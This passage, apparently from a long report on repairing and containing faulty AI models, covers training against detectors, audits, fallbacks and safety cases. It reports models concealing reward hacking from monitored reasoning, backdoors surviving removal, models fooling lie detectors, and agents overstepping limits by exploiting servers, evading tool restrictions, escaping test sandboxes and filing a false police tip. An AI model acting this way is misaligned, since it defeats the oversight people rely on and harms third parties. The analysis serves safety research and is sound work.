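Returning users to an older released model also means going back to earlier weights, but that is a fallback and repairs nothing.

### Training against the detector

When a developer trains against a detector, the quantity that training tries to reduce becomes

$$L = L_{task} + \lambda d$$

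Here $L_{task}$ measures how badly the model performs its task, $d$ is the detector's score and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Removing the fault lowers $d$, but so does any change that leaves the fault in place where the detector can't pick it up. A probe reads only one direction in activation space. Galeone and colleagues, for example, could detect invented names along two very different directions, and training that removed the signal from one could have left it intact in the other.

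Baum (2026) makes a related argument about rewards in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*. Suppose a model gains 1 point for breaking a safety rule and loses 4 if it is caught. Breaking the rule then increases its average reward if the monitor catches fewer than a quarter of violations. A monitor that catches 40% discourages most of them. But if it catches only 10% of one kind of violation, that kind still earns 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.6 points on average, so more training makes it more common and can make the model less safe.

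In a small Google training run that was not part of any product, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally affected the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the run, but signs of reward hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the repair by the reasoning alone would have concluded that the model had improved a lot, when its behaviour had got worse.

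The penalty on the model's reasoning probably caused it to stop mentioning hacking, since mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the penalty. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had reported the same effect in 2025, after deliberately adding such a penalty. A small amount of this training improved the model's behaviour. With more training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it.

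Hubinger and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the backdoors from Anthropic's sleeper agents by training the models on good answers, by reinforcement learning and by adversarial training, in which researchers search for prompts that provoke the bad behaviour and penalise it. The backdoors survived all three methods. Adversarial training could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it behaved well on the researchers' prompts but kept the backdoor. Anthropic later built a probe that detects these models, but it doesn't remove the backdoor.

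Training against a detector does not always fail in this way. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) describes preference training in which a probe for toxic language helped decide which answers a model should prefer. Other probes, held out of the training, still detected toxicity accurately afterwards. When a classifier replaced the probe in training, the held-out probes became much less accurate. In a different test, the researchers added the probe's score as a penalty while the model trained on toxic text. Toxicity rose a little less than it would have without the penalty, but the model partly evaded the probe.

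Cundy and Gleave (2025) found a similar contrast in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They used a lie detector to label the answers in a model's training. With reinforcement learning, some models learned to fool the detector and gave deceptive answers more than 85% of the time. Preference training on ready-made pairs of answers kept the rate below 25% for detectors of realistic quality. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning lets a model try its own answers and find some that deceive both the user and the detector, which training on ready-made pairs does not. Reinforcement learning also produced honest models if the detector caught enough lies, or if the training kept the model close to its original behaviour.

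### Keeping the detector out of training

A developer can instead use the detector only to accept or reject finished models. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* explains the advantage with a numerical example. Suppose 10% of training runs produce an aligned model, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. In 100 runs, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models pass, so a passing model has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer trains every model until it passes, and a misaligned model needs only a tiny change to pass, the test filters out nothing and the chance that a passing model is aligned stays at 10%.

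*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* replies that ordinary training objectives already overlap with such tests, so developers have to choose which detectors to train on and which to keep out of training. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that iterating, or even training, against a detector is more useful the more robust the detector is.

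The numerical example also assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance of success. A reader of the original post objected that attempts are likely to succeed or fail together, because alignment may be easy enough for many methods to work or so hard that almost none do. If so, a failed attempt lowers the chance that the next will succeed.

### Passing an audit after several failures

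Suppose a developer thinks a problem is equally likely to be tractable or intractable. Retraining produces a bad model 10% of the time if the problem is tractable and 90% of the time if it is intractable. An audit misses 10% of bad models and falsely flags 5% of good ones.

A thousand first attempts at a tractable problem would produce 100 bad models, of which 10 pass, and 900 good models, of which 855 pass. A thousand first attempts at an intractable problem would produce 900 bad models, of which 90 pass, and 100 good models, of which 95 pass. Altogether 1,050 models pass and 100 of them are bad, so a model that passes the first time has about a 10% chance of being bad.

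A failure is evidence about the problem as well as about the model. Only 135 of the 1,000 models fail if the problem is tractable, compared with 815 if it is intractable. After one failure, the probability that the problem is intractable therefore rises from 50% to 815/950, or 86%. If $n$ models fail and the next one passes, the probability that the passing model is bad is

$$P(\text{bad}) = \frac{0.135^n \times 0.01 + 0.815^n \times 0.09}{0.135^n \times 0.865 + 0.815^n \times 0.185}$$

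The table shows the results and how they change if the repair also raises the audit's miss rate from 10% to 50% for the model that passes.

| Failures before the pass | Problem intractable, judging by the failures | Passing model bad, miss rate 10% | Passing model bad, miss rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 34% |
| 1 | 86% | 28% | 66% |
| 2 | 97% | 43% | 79% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 48% | 82% |

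With a constant miss rate, the rise from 10% to 48% comes from the three failures, which make it almost certain that the problem is intractable. In that case, nearly half of the models that pass are bad. The audit works as well on the fourth model as on the first, so the rise involves no evasion.

A higher miss rate causes separate harm. Using the audit's findings in training could raise the miss rate, as in Google's accident. Even without any earlier failures, the higher rate increases the chance that a passing model is bad from 10% to 34%.

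These inputs are invented, and a real developer could only guess how likely each of the two cases is. But whenever failures are more common on hard problems, a pass means less after each failure. A developer who keeps trying will also get a pass eventually, after between five and six attempts on average for the intractable problem in this example. A safety case that reports only the final pass therefore leaves out how many models failed before it and what the developer changed each time, and this information can change the conclusion.

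Anthropic acknowledges the danger of evasion in its "bumpers" strategy, in which developers audit a model, correct it and audit it again. It thinks developers could plausibly repeat this cycle thousands of times without seriously weakening the audits, provided they use many different, well-built ones. With only two or three audits, a handful of repetitions could be too many. Automation is likely to make repetition easier. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced A3, an AI agent that corrects safety failures with minimal human intervention.

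### Models built for repair

Repair would be easier if a model had parts that a developer could remove cleanly. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), by the company AE Studio with Anthropic, describes a method called GRAM that builds in such parts from the start. GRAM adds small modules to every layer, one for each category of sensitive knowledge. When the model trains on virology, for example, the virology module learns from the text more often than the general weights do. Deleting the module later removes much of the model's knowledge of virology.

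One test of GRAM used a model with 800 million parameters and four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting modules removed the corresponding abilities nearly as well as filtering, which leaves the data out of training, and general performance stayed close to that of an ordinary model. One training run provides all 16 combinations of the four modules, whereas filtering would require 16 runs. GRAM also worked on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. When half of the training data had no labels, GRAM isolated the sensitive knowledge better than filtering did, because unlabelled text still mainly changed the relevant module.

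For comparison, the researchers used MaxEnt, a method for making a finished model forget. They then retrained all the models on the dangerous material, as an attacker might. The MaxEnt model recovered nearly the full ability of a model trained on all the data, while the GRAM model was much more resistant. MaxEnt had suppressed the knowledge without removing it, and this false repair became apparent only after further training.

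Anthropic has not applied GRAM to its production models, and researchers still have to work out how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions. The method also depends on a list of categories chosen before training, so it shares the weakness of control systems that handle only foreseen faults. Developers can collect and label texts on virology, but it is much less clear what they would put in a module for deception. Honest work such as detecting fraud requires understanding deception, so removing that knowledge could do harm.

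### Telling a repair from a false repair

After retraining a model, a developer can learn more from a detector it did not use in the repair. Suppose the developer runs a second audit on the model that passed after three failures, and this audit has the first one's original error rates but makes independent mistakes. If the model passes again, the probability that it is bad falls from 48% to 9%. If the repair raised the first audit's miss rate to 50%, a second pass lowers the probability from 82% to 32%. The developer can use this evidence only once, because if the model fails and the developer retrains it in response, the second audit becomes part of the repair.

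The held-out detector should also be of a different kind from the one that guided the repair, because two probes on the same activations may make the same mistakes. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* shows that a model's internal features can provide evidence that a behavioural test misses. One model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks gave no misaligned answers on the main behavioural test, but its "toxic persona" feature was unusually active. In other models, the feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, a level at which the test found no misalignment.

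Even an accurate held-out detector may not show whether retraining repaired the model. In the toxicity study, the held-out probes still worked, but the researchers could not tell whether the model had stopped reasoning in toxic ways or only stopped writing toxic answers.

The developer also has to test the model in settings unlike those used for the repair. Baum argues that a model that can distinguish alignment training from ordinary tasks may learn to follow safety rules only during alignment training. Researchers at Anthropic observed something similar in a model that had learned to reward hack on real programming tasks. Safety training with chat-style prompts made it behave well in chat-style tests, but it remained misaligned when it worked as an agent.

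Running more tests of the same kind does not solve this problem. If 1,000 randomly chosen prompts produce no bad answers, the developer can be 95% confident that the fault affects fewer than about 0.3% of prompts like those. If the fault depends on a trigger missing from those prompts, such as the year 2024 for a sleeper agent, the result provides no evidence about the fault.

A model can also pass every safety test because it has lost abilities. For example, a model that no longer attempts difficult programming tasks will not cheat on them, and one that refuses every medical question will not give dangerous medical advice. The developer therefore has to compare the model's performance before and after the repair, both on unrelated work and on the legitimate tasks most similar to those where the fault appeared.

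Retraining the repaired model on a few bad examples can reveal a fault that the repair only suppressed, as Roland and colleagues did with dangerous knowledge. The developer also needs a comparison model that never had the fault, because enough bad examples will corrupt any model. If the fault returns much faster in the repaired model than it develops in the comparison model, the repair probably left it in place. For emergent misalignment, this comparison could show whether 120 examples of secure code removed the misaligned persona or only made it less active.

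## Fallback actions when no repair is available

A developer who has no repair, or cannot tell whether a repair worked, needs a fallback to keep the fault from doing harm. A fallback usually requires less knowledge of the fault than a repair does. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model flatter users, then worked out the causes.

The table lists the main options, roughly from mildest to strongest. The times are rough and assume that the developer has prepared.

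| Fallback | Usual trigger | Who decides | Time to take effect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send flagged cases to a person | Detector score above a threshold | Software, then a reviewer | Minutes to days | Staff and slower answers |
| Send flagged cases to a weaker model | Detector score above a threshold | Software | Seconds | Worse answers to some harmless requests |
| Remove tools or access | A forbidden action or an incident | Software or the developer's staff | Seconds for one task, days for a company | Work that needs the tool |
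| Narrow the permitted uses | Harm in one kind of use | The developer or its customer | Days | Lost users and uses |
| Return to an older model | Bad results after an update | The developer's managers | About a day | Lost improvements |
| Withdraw the model | A fault that milder steps can't contain | The developer's leaders or a government | Hours | No service for anyone |
| Stop training | Faults in a model under development | The developer's leaders | Hours to stop, weeks to restart | Delay and idle computers |

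A fallback works only if it doesn't have the same fault as the system it replaces and the developer has the capacity to run it. Someone also needs the authority to start it in time, which is easier if the developer set a rule for doing so before the fault was detected.

### Sending flagged cases to a person or a weaker model

The hospital with the triage probe could hold each flagged answer until a nurse has read it. The main difficulty is staffing. The detector in the earlier example raised 10,094 alarms per million cases. If a service handles a million cases a day and each alarm takes five minutes to review, 100 nurses working eight hours can check 9,600 alarms. The backlog grows by 494 a day, so after a month a newly flagged answer is held for about a day and a half, which is far too long for a child who has swallowed tablets. Six more nurses would have prevented the backlog.

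Anthropic had a similar problem with the environments in which its models practise tasks during reinforcement learning. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how automated monitors flagged environments that were broken or rewarded cheating, and a person then judged each one. By spring 2026, flaws were appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them. The fallback also failed when reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, because flawed environments then stayed in training longer than they should have.

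A weaker model can take over a flagged request within seconds. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it let users switch to the older Sonnet 4, which it considered less risky, if its weapons classifiers interrupted a conversation. In February 2026, OpenAI began redirecting some requests that looked like risky cybersecurity work from its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2. After a false alarm, the user still gets an answer that is only somewhat worse, so the developer can tolerate many false alarms.

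Sending flagged requests to a weaker model works for dangers that come from a model's ability, such as expert help with a weapon. It is wrong for ordinary mistakes, because a weaker medical model would probably miss more overdoses. Neither a reviewer nor a weaker model helps with requests that the detector doesn't flag, for example when a user splits a harmful task into harmless-looking parts.

### Removing tools and narrowing permitted uses

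On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had told it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. The site's records listed the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police. Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, and they called the delay of more than two months in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to The Business Times in *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026).

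Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several related cases. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and attributed most of the cases to what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task.

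Anthropic is changing its training to make this less likely. But Dmytro Syzov (2026) reports on the Ukrainian site InternetUA that the company acknowledged its alignment training was not yet sufficient for skills such as web search and computer use. Without a reliable repair, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reports that the suspension will last until the company can guarantee control of its agents.

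The suspension prevents further false tips from these evaluations, but it came almost three months after the first tip. It does not cover agents that customers run. It also hinders the repair, because Anthropic can no longer test on the live web whether new training has removed the behaviour.

Developers also have to check that a model can no longer use a tool they have removed. In four earlier incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation. It also asks them to replace "You do not have internet access" with "You should not access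 the internet", because a model told that it has no access may treat real websites as part of the simulation.

In August 2026, Anthropic added a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. If it recognises an attempt, it blocks the action before execution, ends the task and alerts a person. It can't contain attempts it doesn't recognise. The automatic response resembles runtime assurance in control engineering because it doesn't depend on a person deciding in time. This is an easy case for a fallback, since abandoning a test harms no one.

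Narrowing the permitted uses leaves the tools in place but restricts who may use them and for what. Anthropic lets selected partners use Claude Mythos 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards, while ordinary customers get models with safeguards, such as Fable 5. Anthropic can also cut off a single partner. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that it revoked a global telecom company's access to Mythos after the White House objected to the company's ties to the Chinese Communist Party.

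A restriction on use is weaker if it depends on the model's cooperation. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests.

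### Returning to an older model

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025 that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that staff monitored user feedback and internal signals for two days and concluded on Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. This quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version for all users, which took about 24 hours.

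The episode lasted about five days, and OpenAI took most of that time to notice the problem. Its release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model was slightly "off", but the company launched it because other tests looked good and the small group of users who had tried it liked it. OpenAI might therefore have missed the fault even with a slower release, if it had used the same measures. By then, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

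The rollback also removed the improvements the update was meant to bring, such as better use of memory and fresher information. This loss was small because the previous version still worked well and gave more balanced answers. That version may still have had some sycophancy, which OpenAI staff had discussed as a risk in GPT-4o for some time.

Some faults are common to several generations of models. In 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and Mythos 5 all took actions their testers had not intended, so returning to a slightly older Claude would probably not have solved the problem. A fault that comes from pretraining can also appear in every model built on the same base. The developer therefore has to test the older model for the fault that led to the rollback, rather than rely only on the tests it passed when it was new.

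The developer also needs enough computers to run the older model. If that model requires twice as much computing per answer, the same chips can serve only half as many requests. Customers may have adapted their software to the newer model, and that software then has to work with the older one. Even when returning to a version it had used days before, OpenAI needed a day to make the change without causing new problems.

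### Withdrawing a model

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not filter users by nationality, so it disabled both models for every customer, as DHInsights reports. Amazon had raised the alarm after its researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards by giving it flawed code and asking it to fix the bugs. According to PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding with White House officials that same Friday.

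If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it could have kept both models running for Americans. A developer that prepares only crude fallbacks may have to use a stronger one than the fault requires. The severity of the fault is also debatable. The government saw it as a way to extract information for cyberattacks, while critics called the request a routine task in defensive security.

The withdrawal took a product away from hundreds of millions of users, including security firms. It may also have made future faults harder to find. A legal expert quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* asked why a developer would volunteer a model for government testing if a disputed result could lead to a shutdown. Fable 5 was back in general use by the end of August.

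Withdrawal stops a model from doing further harm through the developer's own service. It does not undo what the model has already done, such as its work on the code in the fictional company's robots, and it does not affect copies elsewhere.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and run the model on their own computers. The developer can publish a corrected version and ask websites to remove the old one, but existing copies keep working. Roetzer, commenting on the GPT-4o episode in a Marketing AI Institute article, pointed out that nobody can roll back an open-source model. Users can also remove safeguards from their copies, for instance by deleting the direction that controls refusal. A company that keeps its weights private faces the same problem if they are stolen.

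A developer who plans to publish a model's weights can first offer the model through its own service for some months. If a fault appears in that period, the developer can still roll the model back, but this is no longer possible once the weights are published. A safety case for published weights therefore cannot rely on withdrawing the model.

Shutting down some services causes harm. Suppose a hospital's assistant answers 1,000 messages a day, of which 10 are hazardous, and misses 3 of those 10. If the hospital switches it off and nurses have time to read only 400 messages a day, chosen at random, they will miss about 6 hazardous messages, doubling the number of patients who don't get urgent advice. If the nurses instead read the 400 messages with the highest probe scores, they would find nearly all of the hazardous ones, provided the probe ranks real messages as well as it did in the experiment.

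### Stopping training

A developer can stop training as soon as a fault appears in an unfinished model. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model had also learned to earn a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic changed the environments and resumed training from an earlier checkpoint. Because it had caught the problem early, it discarded only three days of training.

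Two months later, Anthropic froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for roughly a month. Staff had found flawed environments and, in a fraction of runs, settings that accidentally trained models on their own written reasoning. During the freeze, they flagged more than 10% of the environments, each of which had to be fixed before it could return. After the July incidents, Anthropic also paused its riskier environments for several weeks and added a version of the new classifier, modified so that models would not learn to evade it. Some environments were still paused at the end of August.

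An experiment suggests that these pauses addressed a real danger. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, tampered with its own reward, and gave advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training misbehaved less, as did several public models.

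Stopping training does not affect models already in use. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed some releases and paused some training, but neither has stopped altogether.

### Deciding before the alarm

OpenAI had to decide how much weight to give a vague warning from its testers just before launching a model that users liked. It has since committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when the evidence is qualitative and other measures look good. Setting a rule in advance makes such decisions depend less on the pressure to launch.

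Under a rule of this kind, hospital staff could each week insert 50 hazardous test messages with known answers. If the assistant misses three or more, the duty manager switches to nurse review within an hour, and the assistant stays off until a new version has passed a different set of messages. An assistant that misses 10% of hazards would trigger the rule in about 89% of weeks, and one that misses 1% would do so in 1.4% of weeks. The rule is useful only if the duty manager can act without first persuading the supplier.

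A fallback action can start only after someone notices the incident. After the first cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases. In August, a fourth case, from January, turned up in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. A rule requiring a response within an hour of detection would not have helped the organisation affected in January, because detection took about seven months.

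A strict rule can also make people reluctant to report a problem. If crossing a threshold forces a company to stop earning money, its staff have a reason to conclude that the model is just below it.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic gave this incentive as one of its reasons for dropping the most demanding fallback in its policy. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate precautions in place before its models reached the next level of dangerous capability. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that, under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher level would have led to very burdensome precautions or even a pause.

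Anthropic's main reason is competition. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) argues that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others carried on without strong precautions, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

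Anthropic's old commitment was weaker than many people believed. The 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a catastrophe. The second version extended this exception to cases where any developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent precautions.

Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the change and still think it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public promise to pause would have damaged the company's reputation, and keeping it would have shown that the company took the danger seriously. A report that admits a high risk but justifies deployment will not have the same effect. Other companies, many of which modelled their policies on Anthropic's, may now weaken their own without adding anything in return. The critics also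 ask why Anthropic does not push harder for regulation if it believes no company can solve the problem alone.

In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety cited the dropped commitments in a public statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development.

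Williams and Freund were nevertheless more positive. They doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and prefer an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. If Anthropic had used its exception instead, it would have had an incentive to argue that its models added little to the risk. The new policy keeps existing precautions in place and requires regular Risk Reports, which also cover some models the company uses only internally. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by comparing its risk with that of competitors, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. But Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and independent review is required only in narrow circumstances.

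The argument from competition is strongest against a long pause of unknown length and much weaker against a day's rollback or a few weeks without risky training. Despite its freeze in April, Anthropic had Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in use by June. A developer could therefore commit to short pauses with defined conditions for restarting, even if it would not promise to stop until a hard problem is solved. If the commitment did not depend on what competitors did, outsiders could also check it more easily.

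### Keeping a strong model internal

A company can also keep training and using a model without releasing it. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 2026) reports that in November many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

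OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

The incidents of 2026 support Anthropic's point. The false police tip came from an internal evaluation, and the break-ins happened during tests. Keeping a model internal protects the public from misuse by customers, but it does little to stop the model from taking harmful actions on its own. Anthropic also warns of models that could manipulate how their successors are trained and distort the evidence about their safety. This is most likely to happen at AI companies that use such models heavily in their own research. To contain that risk, a developer would have to restrict the model's access inside the company or stop using it.

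### What regulators can compel

The June order came on the day Jassy raised his concerns, which showed how quickly a government can force a withdrawal. Anthropic said the order cited only unspecified national security reasons. Speed is valuable if the danger is real, but a company that does not know the fault cannot repair it or offer a narrower restriction.

The European Union has a slower procedure. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web described these powers in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can ask a provider to take precautions against a systemic risk or to restrict, withdraw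 or recall the model, and it can fine a provider that ignores the request. Before making a request, the Commission may hold talks with the provider and can make any commitments the provider offers binding.

These powers suit models already on sale, but they may not apply to those a company keeps to itself. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, but some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies that month.

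## Which safety arguments need a repair

Some safety arguments rely only on the developer to stop using a faulty model. These don't require a way to repair the model, just as a government doesn't need one to order a company to withdraw it. Other arguments rely on the developer to correct the model, so they also need evidence that the correction works. The two kinds are easy to confuse because both start with a claim about detection.

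Both kinds of argument assume that a detector will find any dangerous fault in time, that the developer will then take a particular action, and that this action will prevent the harm. An argument depends on a repair only if the developer promises to repair the fault.

If a detector is reliable enough and finds nothing, the developer can conclude that the model is sound and needs no repair. Much of the reassurance in published risk reports comes from such clean results, so until a test finds a problem, nobody has to examine the premise that it can be repaired.

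### Models too weak to cause harm

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni et al., 2024) proposes three main arguments that a model will not cause a catastrophe by scheming. A developer can argue that the model cannot scheme, that it could not do serious harm by scheming, or that the controls around it would hold even if it tried to scheme. Evidence that the model is aligned can support the case.

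The argument from inability to cause harm needs no repair, because a model can have many faults and still be unable to cause a catastrophe. The argument assumes that every route to catastrophe requires certain abilities, such as finding a weakness in a company's security and exploiting it unnoticed. The developer has to show that the model lacks at least one necessary ability on each route, that the tests brought out everything it can do, and that nothing in its planned use will supply the missing abilities.

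Interpretability could reveal whether a model deliberately did badly on a test. If researchers found signs of that, a safety argument that relies on the test would fail. Removing the tendency would not be enough to restore the argument, because the developer would also have to measure the model's abilities again.

This kind of argument stops working as models improve. In 2025, Anthropic could still argue that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes of autonomous work. By April 2026, according to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview might have been able to carry out every task needed for the kinds of sabotage Anthropic worries about, given enough computing, no monitoring and the chance to fail and try again. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on the model's limited ability to do such things reliably and in secret. That narrower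 claim makes the company's response when it notices something much more important.

The control argument uses detection, but the response acts on the model's surroundings. For example, a probe might flag a suspicious command so that other software blocks it. Researchers can test this whole chain by playing the part of a malicious model and counting the attacks that do damage, including those a monitor notices too late. Balesni and colleagues give examples of such exercises for an automated software engineer and for a model that monitors outputs. They also acknowledge that developers have not yet established with confidence that many of the assumptions behind the paper's arguments hold.

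### Returning to a weaker model

In 2024, Roger Grosse of Anthropic sketched three possible components of a safety case for models capable of sabotage, with the warning that none of them fully deals with the risk. One of them relies on interpretability. Researchers would use a sparse autoencoder or a similar tool to find "features of high concern", such as the intention to carry out a harmful plan, and monitor the model for them. The argument has four steps:

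1. Researchers can identify these features, which are almost never active in harmless use.
2. The model cannot sabotage the company or undermine its oversight without activating one of them.
3. When one is active, the company analyses the whole session in detail.
4. If they are active more than a handful of times, the company discontinues the model and returns to a weaker one.

The last step, falling back to a weaker model, turns the findings into safety. It doesn't require anyone to know why the original model formed a harmful plan or how to stop it from forming another. But the argument needs two more premises. The weaker model must itself be safe, perhaps because it is too weak to cause a catastrophe, and the sabotage attempts before the switch must not have done irreparable damage. A rule that tolerates a handful of activations is therefore reasonable only if the company can survive that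 many attempts.

Critics of the sketch have asked how researchers would find the features. Autoencoders learn features from examples in which those features are active, and a feature for harmful plans should rarely be active in ordinary use. Researchers could look for it in the model before safety training, in transcripts of harmful behaviour that the model did not write, or in a copy prompted or trained to misbehave. In each case they would have to assume that the same feature becomes active when the finished model plans something harmful by itself.

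Grosse's sketch already lists this as an open problem. If no single feature is reliable enough, a rule could combine several. It might raise an alarm when a feature for harmful intent is active and no feature indicates that the model is attributing the thought to a fictional character. Features for less serious behavior are easier to find because they are also active in harmless settings. For example, a feature for deception may be active when a model plays a dishonest car dealer, and researchers could then test whether it is also active when the model vouches for code that contains a backdoor.

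The second step faces a more fundamental objection. To show that sabotage requires a particular feature, researchers would switch that feature off in a deliberately misaligned model and see whether the sabotage stops. If it does, that model needed the feature for that kind of sabotage, but another model might use different features or a mechanism that the autoencoder missed. Phi-4 kept writing most of its wrong minus signs after researchers intervened at two of the layers responsible, which shows that a model can have several ways of producing even a single character. More capable models will presumably have more ways to commit sabotage, so the evidence would be weaker for the models where the company needs it most.

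In a reply to the sketch, one reader considered a feature that proved necessary in every case of sabotage across a varied and realistic set of misaligned models, and that researchers had found without searching much through those same cases. The reader would be about 80% confident that this feature would catch any particular attempt, and thought that this would cut the risk at least fivefold if the company also had convincing proof and shut the model down. But the reader doubted that such a feature exists. The misaligned models might also deceive their testers by using one feature for all their attempts, though that seemed hard for models at the level Grosse had in mind.

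The fivefold reduction depends on the shutdown happening in time. If the monitor catches 80% of attempts and the company always stops those in time, 20% of the risk remains. If the company stops only three-quarters of the caught attempts, it prevents 60% of all attempts, and the risk falls by a factor of 2.5.

False alarms are also a problem, because the rule ends in withdrawing the model. Suppose "more than a handful" means six or more activations and the model has a billion conversations. The chance of a needless withdrawal would stay below 5% only if the detector averaged no more than about 2.6 false activations across all those conversations, or one in 380 million. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% would reach the limit after about 600 conversations. The company could count only the activations that a reviewer has confirmed, but its protection would then also depend on the reviewers.

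### Retraining until the audits are clean

Samuel Bowman's "bumpers" strategy, which Anthropic published on its Alignment Science Blog, relies on repair. Bowman claims that developers can catch and fix misalignment even if they cannot reliably predict whether a given attempt to align a model will succeed.

The developer audits a model several times during fine-tuning, using many methods in parallel. If a warning sign appears, the developer looks for its approximate cause, rewinds the fine-tuning as far as necessary, changes it and trains the model again. The developer repeats this process until the model appears to be well aligned. The developer continues monitoring after release, and returns to the search for a cause if a serious warning sign appears.

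Bowman's statement of the hypothesis behind this is that the process is fairly likely to converge, after a reasonably small number of rounds, on a model that shows no more warning signs, and that such a model is very likely to be aligned. The first part is a repair premise, because it is a prediction that changes to training will make the signs disappear. If the second part is true, a false repair, in which the signs disappear but the model is still misaligned, is unlikely.

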